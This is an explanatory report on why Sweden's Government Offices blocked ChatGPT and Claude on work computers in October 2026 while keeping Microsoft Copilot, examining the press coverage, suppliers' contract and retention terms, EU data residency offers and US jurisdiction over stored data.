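# Why Sweden's Government Offices kept Microsoft Copilot while blocking ChatGPT and Claude

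## What the Government Offices blocked, kept and said

The Government Offices of Sweden (Regeringskansliet) are a single authority made up of the Prime Minister's Office and the ministries. On Monday 26 October 2026 they blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, two AI assistants from American companies, on their staff's work computers. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, stayed available. All three do broadly the same job. A user types a question or attaches a document, and the assistant answers, summarises, translates or drafts.

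The Government Offices briefly explained to their own employees why they treated Copilot differently from ChatGPT and Claude. The public knows about the decision from internal information that Swedish journalists obtained, and from foreign reports that mixed this information with their writers' own explanations.

In January 2025 the Agency for Digital Government and the Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) launched national guidelines to encourage public bodies to use generative AI. The government had commissioned the guidelines in July 2024 and, according to IMY's *National guidelines for generative AI in public administration are launched* (2025), they are meant to help administrators use the technology safely, ethically and efficiently. *Sverige strammer inn på KI* (Jørgenrud, 2026) reports that the October block aims to bring AI use into tools the employer has approved, which would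 be compatible with that policy.

### The notice and the block

Ekot, the news programme of the public broadcaster Swedish Radio, broke the story on Friday 23 October. The news agency TT summarised it the same day in a dispatch that Dagens PS published as *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (2026). From the following Monday, staff would no longer be able to reach ChatGPT or Claude from their work computers. The block was meant to ensure that they used the Government Offices' approved services, including Copilot.

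Mikael Wettercrantz, the digitalisation director, gave the reason on the intranet, writing that using AI services without agreements can have "consequences for our information security". TT put only those last five words in quotation marks, so the condition "without agreements" is TT's paraphrase. That condition is the only part of the statement that distinguishes one AI service from another, since every assistant that receives government documents has consequences for information security.

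On the day the block took effect, Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reported the Swedish side's explanation that some employees were already using AI services, although there were no agreements with the companies to protect the information they shared. So the block was a response to existing use as well as a precaution. The article also reported that when an employee tries to open a blocked service, the system redirects them to Copilot.

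The block is narrower than a full ban. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here's why* (2026) described it as covering the browser-based versions, meaning the public websites. TT reported that it applied to work computers and did not mention phones. A filter on a work computer cannot stop an official from opening ChatGPT on a private phone, and TT did not say whether a rule forbids this. Some staff can also still use both assistants through an internal platform, Intric.

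### Models, services and agreements

Much of the confusion in the coverage comes from using "ChatGPT" or "Claude" to mean both a model and a service. A model is the trained AI system that produces answers. A service is the product people use to access a model, with its own accounts, contract and data handling. Several services can use the same model, and different companies may run them on different terms. PCWPlus' *A svéd kormányzat blokkolta a ChatGPT-t és a Calude-ot biztonsági okokból* correctly reported that the Government Offices blocked one way of accessing the models without banning the models themselves.

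The prompt an official sends to the service includes the typed text and any attached files. An official who pastes a draft bill into a chat window and asks for a summary has sent the whole draft. The model processes it on servers that the service's operator runs or rents. The operator may also store it, for example so that the user can return to the conversation later. The user sees none of this. The account's terms set how long the operator keeps the text and what else it may do with it.

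This is why it matters who holds the account. An employee who opens a personal ChatGPT or Claude account accepts the supplier's terms as a private customer. The employer is not a party to that contract, cannot instruct the supplier to delete anything, and may not know that the account exists.

TT's Swedish word for Wettercrantz's "agreements", *avtal*, covers both data processing agreements and ordinary purchase contracts. EU law requires a data processing agreement when a company handles personal data on a customer's behalf, and the agreement binds the company to the customer's instructions. But ministries also have to protect other material, such as negotiating positions, which can be highly sensitive without containing personal data. The safer reading is that the blocked services lacked whatever kind of agreement the Government Offices require, not necessarily a data processing agreement,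 and that the requirement is not public.

### The review of Copilot and the product behind the name

The Government Offices strengthened Copilot's security, but it is unclear whether staff were already using the tool. Il Post reported that the Government Offices authorised it after a risk assessment and the introduction of further safeguards, and PCWPlus also described a review followed by approval under stricter security settings. The accounts of two other sources differ slightly. In *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích*, the Czech journalist Dolejš, who linked to Swedish Radio's article, wrote that the Government Offices strengthened Copilot's security after an internal review and, for security reasons, did not disclose how. InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026), which cited Swedish Radio and the public television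 broadcaster SVT, similarly described specialists tightening the security of a tool that staff were allowed to use.

In both versions, the Government Offices found Copilot's existing protection insufficient and changed something. They keep the changes secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they used settings open to any Microsoft customer or negotiated special terms. Other public bodies that want to make the same decision could copy the settings, but would have to negotiate any special terms themselves.

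Neither Il Post nor Dolejš mentioned a comparable review of ChatGPT or Claude. The Government Offices may have reviewed the two services and failed them, or may never have assessed a business version of either because there was no agreement to assess. Wettercrantz's wording fits the second possibility better but does not prove it. Wettercrantz referred to services "without agreements" and did not claim that ChatGPT or Claude is technically weaker than Copilot.

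There is a further gap. Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products, and three of them could be relevant here:

- Consumer Copilot is the version for private individuals, comparable to a personal ChatGPT account.
- Copilot Chat is a chat assistant for people who sign in with a work account. It does not need the full paid licence.
- Microsoft 365 Copilot is the paid work assistant, which can draw on the organisation's own email, files and meetings.

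TT wrote only of "the AI tool Microsoft Copilot", and Il Post, Dolejš and PCWPlus were no more specific, so the exact product has to be inferred. Consumer Copilot is the least likely, since a private account with Microsoft would have the same problem that Wettercrantz objected to in the other services. Of the two work products, Copilot Chat seems the more likely destination for the redirect, because the Government Offices could send every employee there without buying each of them a full licence. Some staff may well have Microsoft 365 Copilot too.

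The risk depends considerably on whether the assistant can search an official's mailbox and shared folders. If it can, the concern is whether access to those folders was properly restricted in the first place. An assistant that sees only what the official pastes into it exposes one document at a time.

### Other Swedish authorities

Others had acted against AI services before the Government Offices blocked ChatGPT and Claude. The Government Offices had also previously blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese company's chatbot, according to InternetUA. They have therefore blocked one Chinese and two American services, while the approved service named in the press is also American. Neither a preference for European suppliers nor distrust of Chinese ones can alone explain this pattern.

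Ekot also surveyed other authorities, according to a TT summary published by Dagens PS. The Tax Agency had introduced blocks, as had the National Board of Institutional Care, which runs compulsory care for young people and for adults with addictions. The Enforcement Authority, which collects debts, was still preparing its decision. All three hold intimate information about individuals, so their caution is unsurprising. These cases show that the Government Offices were not alone, but they do not establish a national trend, because Sweden has several hundred state agencies and TT did not report how many Ekot had asked.

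These agencies are not part of the Government Offices. Each had reached its own position at its own pace, which is a good indication that no single order covers the Swedish state.

The most concrete evidence of Swedish officials misusing AI tools comes from another authority, the Transport Administration, which is responsible for state roads and railways. An internal audit there found that staff had entered sensitive information into ten AI tools, Dolejš reported. PCWPlus mentioned that employees also mishandled the answers they got back.

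The figure of ten counts tools. Neither report gives the number of incidents, the number of employees involved or the seriousness of what they disclosed, so the figure could reflect widespread carelessness or a dozen isolated lapses. Neither report names the tools either. If Copilot was among them, the audit would support better staff training at least as strongly as it supports blocking particular websites.

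A block also does nothing about the second failing, because officials can rely too heavily on an approved assistant's answers just as easily. The audit does support the more modest point behind Wettercrantz's notice, which is that employees left to themselves spread work material across many services, and the employer then has no practical way to check what each supplier does with it. But the audit concerned the Transport Administration's staff, and TT did not present it as a ground for the Government Offices' decision.

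### What the press added

Two foreign reports overstated the scope of the decision. 24 Канал, in a Ukrainian report headlined *Швеція заборонила ChatGPT та Claude у державних установах*, said that Sweden had banned the two assistants in state institutions generally. Enikos, in the Greek report *Σουηδία* (2026), said that the restriction applied to employees of the state services. The decision covers the Government Offices' own work systems, and PCWPlus stated explicitly that it does not apply to all state employees or to the public. Even "Swedish government", the phrase in most English headlines, is imprecise, because the Government Offices acted as an employer, for their own staff.

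The Government Offices have approved other services besides Copilot. TT introduced Copilot with the word *däribland* ("among them") and did not list the others, and the Government Offices have not publicly ranked any of them. Accounts that mention only Copilot can also give the impression that it was the only one chosen from a comparison of AI tools.

Much of the foreign coverage goes back to one article in the technology magazine TechRadar, *ChatGPT and Claude blocked by Swedish government over "problematic" security concerns* (Collins, 2026). In the reports that relied on TechRadar, "problematic" describes the Transport Administration's audit, and the word probably comes from there. Its use in the headline misleadingly suggests that the Government Offices had examined the two assistants and found them problematic. Collins's summary line warned of "unregulated AI platforms", which is also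 misleading if taken literally, because EU data protection law applies to ChatGPT and Claude whether or not a ministry has signed a contract. PCWPlus, working from the same article, reported more precisely that the employees' use was not covered by suitable contracts and security rules.

Wettercrantz's statement changed as other outlets repeated it. In TT's version, the problem is use "without agreements". Dolejš wrote of "unapproved" services, which is a different test, since an employer may refuse to approve a service even after signing a contract for it. InternetUA called the consequences "negative". 24 Канал quotes the director as speaking of unregulated platforms and "Shadow IT", meaning software that employees use without the IT department's approval. That may be a fuller extract from the intranet notice, or a journalist may have added the explanation inside the quotation. Until someone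 publishes the notice, TT's shorter wording is the better one to rely on.

The explanations most relevant to the comparison with Copilot concern model training and where the data goes. 24 Канал wrote that information staff enter without a corporate agreement may reach the developers and help train future models, and may end up in American data centres in breach of European rules. PCWPlus raised the same two concerns. Neither outlet attributed them to Wettercrantz or anyone else at the Government Offices. Enikos went further and presented the fear of training as the motive for the decision.

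TT's summary of the internal information mentions neither of these worries. They are the journalists' explanation of why such a block would make sense. Both are reasonable, and an official might well have had them in mind, since "information security" is broad enough to include them. Enikos's claim that Copilot stays available under a special security agreement also goes beyond the summary. The stated reason implies that some agreement with Microsoft exists, but not that it is special or deals with security in particular.

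24 Канал gave a more specific reason for the DeepSeek block, concern about breaches of EU data protection law, but attributed the block to Sweden as a country. InternetUA attributed it to the Government Offices, which fits better with how the later blocks came about.

Dagens PS, Il Post, Dolejš and PCWPlus quoted nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, and the only official they quoted was Wettercrantz. On 6 November, Jørgenrud, writing for the Norwegian technology site Digi, described the block as still in force, and the press does not seem to have reported any change since. Digi had been asking the Norwegian authorities since late October whether their employees may use open AI services on work machines, but had not yet received a clear answer.

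## What a contract changes in how prompts are handled

We can test the reason Wettercrantz gave against OpenAI's documents, because the company supplies ChatGPT to both private individuals and organisations. Suppose an official pastes a 300-word draft of Sweden's negotiating position on fishing quotas into ChatGPT and asks for a tighter version. The draft sets out what Sweden will demand and what it would settle for, and it names two foreign officials. If OpenAI treats that text very differently under a personal account than under an organisation's account, an agreement matters a good deal, however good the product is.

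ChatGPT's personal plans are Free, Plus and Pro. Organisations can choose ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or the API. Enterprise gives administrators more control than Business, and the API lets an organisation's own software send prompts to the models.

The table compares OpenAI's two sets of terms as they stood in 2026, to show how much an agreement changes when the supplier stays the same. Anthropic also sells Claude to both organisations and individuals, and Microsoft supplies Copilot on its own terms. Neither company's retention periods or audit rights can be inferred from OpenAI's. A subprocessor is another company that the supplier uses to handle the customer's data.

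| | Personal ChatGPT account | ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on prompts | On by default; the user can opt out | Off by default; the organisation can opt in | Off by default; the organisation can opt in |
| Retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days | Until a user or a retention policy deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days | Normally 30 days; zero retention for qualifying customers |
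| Who may read prompts on OpenAI's side | Authorised staff and contractors, including for model improvement unless the user opts out | Authorised people under a duty of confidentiality | Authorised staff and contractors, for support, abuse investigations and legal compliance |
| Who can delete | The user | The user and, depending on plan and settings, the employer's administrator | OpenAI deletes automatically |
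| Employer's audit rights | None | One audit a year at the customer's expense, or a summary of OpenAI's audit reports | The same |
| Notice of new subprocessors | None to the employer | Notice, then 30 days to object | The same |

### The draft in a personal account

On a personal account, OpenAI may train its models on the draft unless the official has changed a setting. Data sharing is on by default for paid Plus and Pro accounts as well as Free ones, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model*.

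According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out exempts only new conversations from training, so an official who pastes the draft on Monday and changes the setting on Tuesday has no assurance that Monday's text won't be used. Users who have opted out could also easily lose the exemption for a conversation by accident. If they click thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including anything pasted into it.

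Training is probably not the main danger for a single short document, though several foreign reports focused on it. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using an enormous quantity of text, and a model is unlikely to reproduce 300 words that appeared in that text only once. OpenAI also takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. This protects the two officials named in the draft more than it protects Sweden, because a filter for personal information isn't designed to remove a fallback position on herring.

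People may also read the draft, which is a more direct exposure. OpenAI lets a limited number of authorised employees and outside service providers see content from personal accounts when they investigate abuse or security incidents, give support or handle legal matters. Unless the user has opted out, they may also read it to improve the models. OpenAI logs this access and requires its authorised personnel to take security and privacy training first. It may also send selected portions of content to service providers for safety work and data annotation, in which people label examples.

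This arrangement is tolerable for most private users, but a ministry would hardly choose it for information about how far it would go in a negotiation. OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want "reviewed or used".

The draft then stays in the account until the official deletes it. After that, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. It makes exceptions for security and legal obligations, and for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account. De-identification protects the official better than the employer, because the text still reveals the negotiating position without the official's name.

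A careful official can avoid much of this by using a temporary chat. These chats do not appear in the history, and OpenAI does not use them for training, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. The right settings make a personal account fairly similar to a business one in training and retention.

But the employer cannot impose or check those settings. If the official changes jobs, they keep the account and any drafts still saved in it.

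### What a business plan changes

A business plan reverses the default on using prompts for training. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* states that the company does not train on prompts or answers from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or the API unless the organisation explicitly opts in.

The choice also passes from the official to the employer, which matters at least as much. According to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, an administrator may be able to access, export, audit, retain and delete the data in an employee's account, and share it with OpenAI for model improvement. The draft's protection therefore depends on the account's settings as well as the agreement. A badly configured business account could allow the draft to be used for training, which a carefully configured personal account would prevent.

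The business plans differ considerably in how much control they give the organisation. According to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*, administrators on that plan cannot read members' chats through usage statistics, and the organisation cannot export its data. Members can share a conversation by link with others in the same workspace (the organisation's own area within ChatGPT), and the organisation cannot switch this off without moving to Enterprise.

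Outsiders who open such a link do not see the conversation. But in a workspace shared by all the ministries, an official at the Ministry of Culture who received the link could read the fisheries draft. That official could also continue the conversation privately, and the text might then appear in two people's histories.

OpenAI's enterprise privacy page describes stronger powers for the employer. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes in companies' published terms, recorded a revision of the page on 28 May 2026. Previously, only users could view their conversations within the organisation. Administrators can now also view, export and delete them, and they control how long the workspace keeps its data. This is hard to reconcile with the help page for ChatGPT Business, so the new wording probably describes Enterprise. A ministry that wanted to be able to find and delete a misplaced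 draft would need to confirm which product the wording covers before signing.

An agreement narrows OpenAI's own access to the draft but does not end it. OpenAI's July 2026 wording, quoted by ConductAtlas, restricts API data access to specialised contractors and to authorised employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance. Model improvement is not among the purposes listed for employees.

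OpenAI may also run any business data through automated classifiers and safety tools, partly to understand how customers use its services, so software may scan the draft even if nobody reads it.

The strictest retention option, zero data retention, is available only through the API. OpenAI normally deletes API prompts and answers after 30 days, but qualifying organisations can choose to have none retained. They then have to build or buy the interface their staff will use.

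### Audits, subprocessors and personal data

Business customers also get a data processing agreement. In the standard version, the Data Processing Addendum, OpenAI (2025) agrees to process customer data only to deliver the service and only on the customer's instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. Customers in the European Economic Area contract with OpenAI's Irish company. A customer can accept the version in force since 1 January 2026 without negotiation, by clicking "I agree", accepting an order form or using the business service.

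The addendum gives the customer a fairly limited right to audit how OpenAI handles the customer's data, once a year and only as far as data protection law requires. The customer must pay for the audit, have a confidentiality agreement in place first and disrupt OpenAI's business as little as possible. Where the law allows, OpenAI may offer a summary of its existing audit reports instead. In either case, the results count as OpenAI's confidential information.

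An annual inspection could show whether OpenAI deletes what it has agreed to delete, though it would be unlikely to reveal what happened to one 300-word draft. An employer has no contractual right to check deletion on an employee's personal account.

The customer approves OpenAI's current list of subprocessors in advance and can object to additions, but has no veto. OpenAI may announce a change in a blog post or a notification within the service, and it emails only customers who have subscribed to such notices. The customer then has 30 days to object, so one that has assigned nobody to read the notices would lose most of the benefit of this right. If they cannot resolve the objection within a further 30 days, either side may end the affected service, and OpenAI refunds fees paid in advance. OpenAI remains liable for what its subprocessors do, within the limits of the main agreement.

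OpenAI must also notify the customer of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where the law permits, of a law enforcement demand for the customer's data. An employer whose staff use personal accounts has no contractual right to either notice.

The most serious limitation for a ministry is that the addendum defines "Customer Data" as personal data that OpenAI processes for the customer. In the example, that covers the two named officials but not Sweden's fallback position on fishing quotas, which the ministry most needs to protect. In practice OpenAI probably stores the whole draft in the same way, but the ministry could not rely on the addendum's audit, deletion and subprocessor clauses for the sentences that contain no personal data. For those, it would need confidentiality terms in the main services agreement or specially negotiated terms. If the *avtal* that the Government Offices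 require must protect all their information, clicking "I agree" to this addendum would not be enough.

### When the terms change

An official who carefully checks the personal terms before pasting in text may still find that the provider keeps it longer than expected. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats in the New York Times's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI confirmed that it had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. Some users had believed their deleted chats were gone and were angry to learn otherwise. A draft that an official deleted that summer could have remained on OpenAI's systems well beyond the usual 30 days.

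The order concerned storage, and OpenAI told customers that it did not affect the training policy for personal or business accounts. As of late 2026, OpenAI's consumer data page gives deletion within 30 days as the normal rule and does not mention the order, which suggests that deletion has resumed. The exception for legal reasons remains, so another court order could stop deletion again.

A business agreement might not have kept the draft out of reach of the order. VentureBeat quoted the software engineer Simon Willison, who expected that paying API customers might move to suppliers whose retention policies the order did not override, which implies that it reached at least some business customers. OpenAI's current addendum also allows the company to keep data after a contract ends if the law requires it. Zero data retention is better protection because it leaves the supplier with little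 to preserve.

Anthropic changed its own training and retention terms for personal Claude accounts in 2025, whereas a court overrode OpenAI's terms. The difference matters little to an employer, which has no say in either kind of change.

Terms for organisations change too. In May 2026, OpenAI revised its enterprise privacy page and widened the exception to the 30-day deletion rule. Previously it could keep deleted conversations for longer only if the law required it. It may now also do so when this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm, which leaves more to its own judgement. An organisation with an agreement at least has someone to complain to and can decline to renew.

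### How far the missing agreement explains the choice

The reason the Government Offices gave is sound for personal accounts. A careful employee could reduce some of the draft's exposure by changing settings, but an employer with thousands of staff cannot sensibly rely on all of them to do so.

The reason is much weaker as an explanation of why Copilot is acceptable and ChatGPT and Claude are not, because OpenAI and Anthropic also sell agreements to organisations. "Without agreements" was the Government Offices' situation with both companies in October 2026, and they could change it by signing one. The reason also doesn't show that Copilot handles a negotiating position more safely than ChatGPT Enterprise or a business version of Claude would. Showing that would require comparing the agreements, and the Government Offices have not published the one that covers Copilot.

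Still, an agreement that the Government Offices could have signed does not protect an official using a personal account today. Signing one also creates work, because someone has to choose the retention settings, read the subprocessor notices in time to object and decide whether to pay for an audit. An employer that already does this for one assistant may reasonably decline to do it for two more that do much the same job. This explanation is an inference from OpenAI's terms, and Wettercrantz's quoted statement does not mention cost or workload.

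The press accounts, including those by TT in Dagens PS and by Dolejš, do not say whether the Government Offices asked OpenAI or Anthropic for an agreement or turned one down. The Government Offices may never have asked, may have found the standard terms too weak, or may have decided that the services they had already approved were enough. Euronews referred to "security concerns over data processing", which would fit any of these explanations.

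The only relevant clue is that some staff can still use both assistants through Intric. The Government Offices evidently accept OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on some conditions, so they probably don't have a blanket refusal to deal with either company.

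## Where prompts are processed and which country's law reaches them

Journalists raised the concern that officials' text could end up in American data centres, so any link between data location and the Government Offices' block is an inference. The link is worth testing because in October 2026 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic made European customers different promises about where they process prompts.

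Where the data goes involves three separate questions: where the supplier stores a prompt, where the model processes it, and which state can force the company to hand over the text. In the earlier example of the draft on fishing quotas, the supplier stores the draft and the answer on a disk, which could be in Sweden or in Virginia. To write the tighter version, it sends the text to the chips that run the model, a step called inference. Those chips may be in a different country from the disk, though they need the text for only a few seconds. A government's power to demand the draft depends mostly on which company controls the data and which courts that company must obey, and much less on where the disk is.

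### How the EU Data Boundary works

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's commitment to store and process European organisations' data within the EU and the four EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). It has covered customers' own content since January 2023, certain personal data from Microsoft's logs since January 2024, and material from support cases since February 2025.

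According to Microsoft's *Overview of the EU Data Boundary*, a Microsoft 365 customer qualifies for the boundary if it signed up from an EU or EFTA country and has not bought Multi-Geo, an add-on that lets an organisation keep data in several regions. The Government Offices presumably signed up from Sweden. Whether they have bought Multi-Geo is not public.

If they qualify, the commitment covers the whole fishing draft. Microsoft defines "Customer Data" as everything the customer provides through the service, including text and files. That is broader than the personal data covered by OpenAI's standard data processing agreement.

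Microsoft then stores the draft and runs Copilot on it in data centres inside the boundary. It lists 15 countries, including Sweden, where it has or has announced such centres, and the boundary alone would let it process the draft in any of them. Microsoft also lists Sweden among the places that qualify, on certain conditions, for storing Copilot conversations in their own region.

Using Copilot also creates logs of who did what and when. Microsoft replaces the names in them with artificial identifiers and keeps these logs inside the boundary too. If the Government Offices attached the draft to a support request, Microsoft would store that copy in Europe, as it promises for all support material, but it does not promise to process it there.

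Microsoft's *Empowering Europe* (2025) confirms that the boundary also covers Copilot Chat, so the commitment applies to either work product the Government Offices are likely to use.

For a ministry, the exceptions to Microsoft's EU Data Boundary matter more than where the data is stored. According to Microsoft's *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services*, personnel outside Europe can remotely access data that remains stored in Europe, so an engineer in the United States may be able to see some of it.

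Microsoft also sends limited data abroad to detect and investigate cyberattacks, and customers cannot opt out. It encrypts and pseudonymises the data and restricts who may see them. Other transfers depend on the customer's choices, which in October 2026 included turning on Anthropic's models within Copilot. Those models were then outside the EU Data Boundary, but *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026) announced a change in November.

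In November 2025 Microsoft extended the commitment explicitly to AI processing, "except as otherwise directed by the customer". In the same announcement, it promised that all customer data would stay "exclusively in the EU". That promise is too strong, because the boundary includes Norway and Switzerland, and the security transfers happen without a customer's direction.

### Peak demand and the Swedish option

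At times of peak demand, Microsoft may run inference on European prompts outside the boundary, in the United States, Canada or Australia, if the customer's settings allow it. It introduced this arrangement, called flex routing, in spring 2026. Stored data remains in Europe, apart from limited pseudonymised data.

A prompt processed abroad may include more than the typed question. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* (2026) explains that Copilot looks up relevant material and bundles it with the prompt before the prompt is processed. An official with the full Microsoft 365 Copilot licence who asks for a summary of the quota talks could therefore send several colleagues' emails to Canada along with the question.

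Accounts conflict on whether flex routing is on by default. Microsoft first told administrators that it would turn the setting on for existing European customers on 17 April unless they objected. After criticism, it reversed this at least in part. ITdaily's *Microsoft keeps Copilot data within the EU by default* reported that customers would now have to opt in, as Microsoft had confirmed to the Dutch technology site Tweakers. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* (2026), by the software reseller schneider.im, describes a narrower reversal, in which the setting might be off for large companies, schools and public bodies but on for others. Microsoft's help page still describes it as on by default for eligible customers who joined after 25 March 2026.

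Flex routing was most likely off by default for the Government Offices under all of these accounts except the original plan, because they are a public body and probably a long-standing customer. An administrator can change the setting at any time, and turning it off would be an obvious part of the Government Offices' undisclosed security changes to Copilot.

Microsoft made a stricter promise in November 2025, when it announced that it would offer in-country processing of Microsoft 365 Copilot prompts and answers in 15 countries. Australia, India, Japan and the United Kingdom were to get it by the end of 2025, and Sweden was among the eleven due to get it in 2026.

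The promise applies only "under normal operations", which the announcement does not define. A data centre failure would presumably not count as normal, and a chip shortage might not either. The promise covers only models that Microsoft hosts on its Azure OpenAI service. It also names Microsoft 365 Copilot but not Copilot Chat, so it might not cover officials whom the block redirects to Copilot Chat.

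These announcements do not show that the Swedish option was available when the block began on 26 October 2026. Microsoft's Swiss press release gave the end of 2026 as the deadline, and heise online's *Microsoft* (2025) reported that the company would announce exact dates later, so Microsoft could have met the deadline by launching the option in December. Processing in Sweden therefore cannot safely count among the reasons for keeping Copilot, though Microsoft already offered processing within the EU Data Boundary.

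### What OpenAI and Anthropic offered in Europe

The table shows the offers as of late 2026. Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service that lets customers use AI models from several companies, including Anthropic.

| | Copilot for work | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude's developer platform, direct from Anthropic | Claude in Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage in Europe | Yes | Yes, for new customers who choose it | No, US only | Yes, with a European regional endpoint |
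| Inference in Europe | Yes, unless flex routing is on | Yes, for eligible customers who have it enabled | No guarantee; US or worldwide | Yes, with a European regional endpoint |
| Main limitation | Remote access and security transfers | Other processing may happen elsewhere | No European setting | The customer needs its own interface |

OpenAI began to offer European storage in February 2025 and European inference in January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). By the time of the block, a ministry could have bought a version of ChatGPT that stored conversations and ran the model in Europe. Enterprise customers pay nothing extra for European storage.

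OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* limits the European storage option to new ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers and eligible API users. The option does not cover ChatGPT Business or personal plans, so officials who used their own accounts had no guarantee that their data would be stored in Europe. An organisation also needs European storage before it can have European inference.

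The inference guarantee covers only work done on GPUs, the specialised chips that run the model. If the official uploads the fishing draft as a Word file, OpenAI may first extract its text on ordinary processors outside Europe. Pasting the text avoids that step, though OpenAI may still route the request through servers outside Europe. An official who turns on web search or connects an outside app sends information to another company, which handles it under its own terms. Features still in testing have no residency guarantee.

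Copilot has a modest advantage here because Microsoft's commitment covers processing in general, with listed exceptions, while OpenAI's guarantee covers one kind of processing and does not cover most others. The difference is fairly small when an official pastes text into a chat and larger when they upload documents.

In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would handle eligible API customers' requests from new European projects in Europe, with zero data retention. Copilot's standard terms do not offer this.

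Anthropic's direct offer was much weaker because it had no European setting. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, customers of its developer platform could choose to have inference run in the United States or anywhere in the world, and Anthropic stored their data only in the United States. Choosing the United States for inference cost 10 per cent more than letting Anthropic pick the location.

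European customers could avoid this by buying Claude through another provider. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists European storage and processing through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It cites the European Parliament, which used Claude through Bedrock to make 2.1 million archive documents more accessible, though archive documents are much less sensitive than a position in ongoing negotiations.

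The law firm Heuking (2026) distinguishes two Claude products in Amazon's catalogue whose names are easy to confuse. Amazon runs Claude in Amazon Bedrock and can process prompts in Frankfurt. Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS, which offered no European residency at launch, so a customer who picks it by mistake loses the European guarantee.

Prompts sent to a Swedish data region can also be processed elsewhere. When Anthropic and Microsoft made Claude generally available in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for software developers, customers could set it up in a Swedish region. But a practitioner quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) pointed out that the deployment type was "Global Standard", so inference could happen anywhere. In late November Anthropic still listed Foundry in Europe as "coming soon".

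Where prompts are processed therefore helps distinguish Copilot from the version of Claude that Anthropic sold directly. It distinguishes Copilot only slightly from ChatGPT Enterprise, and hardly at all from Claude models that Amazon or Google runs in Europe.

### Why location does not settle jurisdiction

Storing data in Europe does not keep American investigators out, because US courts can order companies to hand over data held abroad. In 2013 US prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court agreed with it in 2016. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court.

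The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American companies. Storing a Swedish prompt in Ireland does not exempt it from disclosure if the American parent can retrieve it. A customer's contract with OpenAI's Irish company probably would not prevent disclosure either, as long as the parent controls the data.

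Under the act, US agencies still need a legal instrument to obtain European data. For the content of messages, they normally need a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause of a crime. American trade officials could not get one just to learn about Swedish fishing quotas.

Intelligence services have other powers that matter more to a foreign ministry. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies compel American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. A foreign government's negotiating position fits the purpose of that law much better than the purpose of an ordinary criminal investigation.

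A provider can resist an order that would make it break another country's law. The CLOUD Act contains a procedure for this, but it applies only when the other country has an agreement with the United States under the act. The United Kingdom and Australia have one, and the EU began negotiating in 2019. Without an agreement, a provider must rely on more general legal principles, and the outcome is harder to predict.

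On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US authorities without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux, who was under oath, said he could not guarantee this, but added that such a case had never occurred.

The admission applies equally to Sweden because it follows from Microsoft's American ownership, not French law. Microsoft's statement that it had never happened suggests that the risk was small in practice, but this is the company's own account, and US law can require a provider to keep some demands secret.

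The US government can also interfere with a service without asking for any data. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that Washington had cut foreign access to Anthropic's top models.

If exposure to American law had been the Government Offices' main concern, they would have had about as much reason to block Copilot as to block ChatGPT or Claude. They might still have accepted the risk for Microsoft, a supplier they already depended on, but not for two more suppliers. Nothing they have said publicly confirms this.

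### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

The Data Privacy Framework deals with the separate issue of whether a European organisation may send personal data to an American company at all. In July 2023 the European Commission decided that American companies that join the framework protect personal data adequately, so European organisations can send them this data without additional safeguards, such as the Commission's standard contract clauses for transfers abroad.

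The decision relies on a 2022 American executive order that limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and lets Europeans complain to a new Data Protection Review Court. The EU's Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the new framework as well, arguing that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior approval. The EU's General Court rejected the case on 3 September 2025, which left the framework in force. But the General Court considered only the situation in 2023, so it did not decide whether later events had weakened the protection. In January 2025, for example, three members of the American board that oversees privacy in intelligence work were removed, which left the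 board without a quorum.

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. Appeals there often take well over a year, so organisations that rely on the framework have had to plan in case they lose it.

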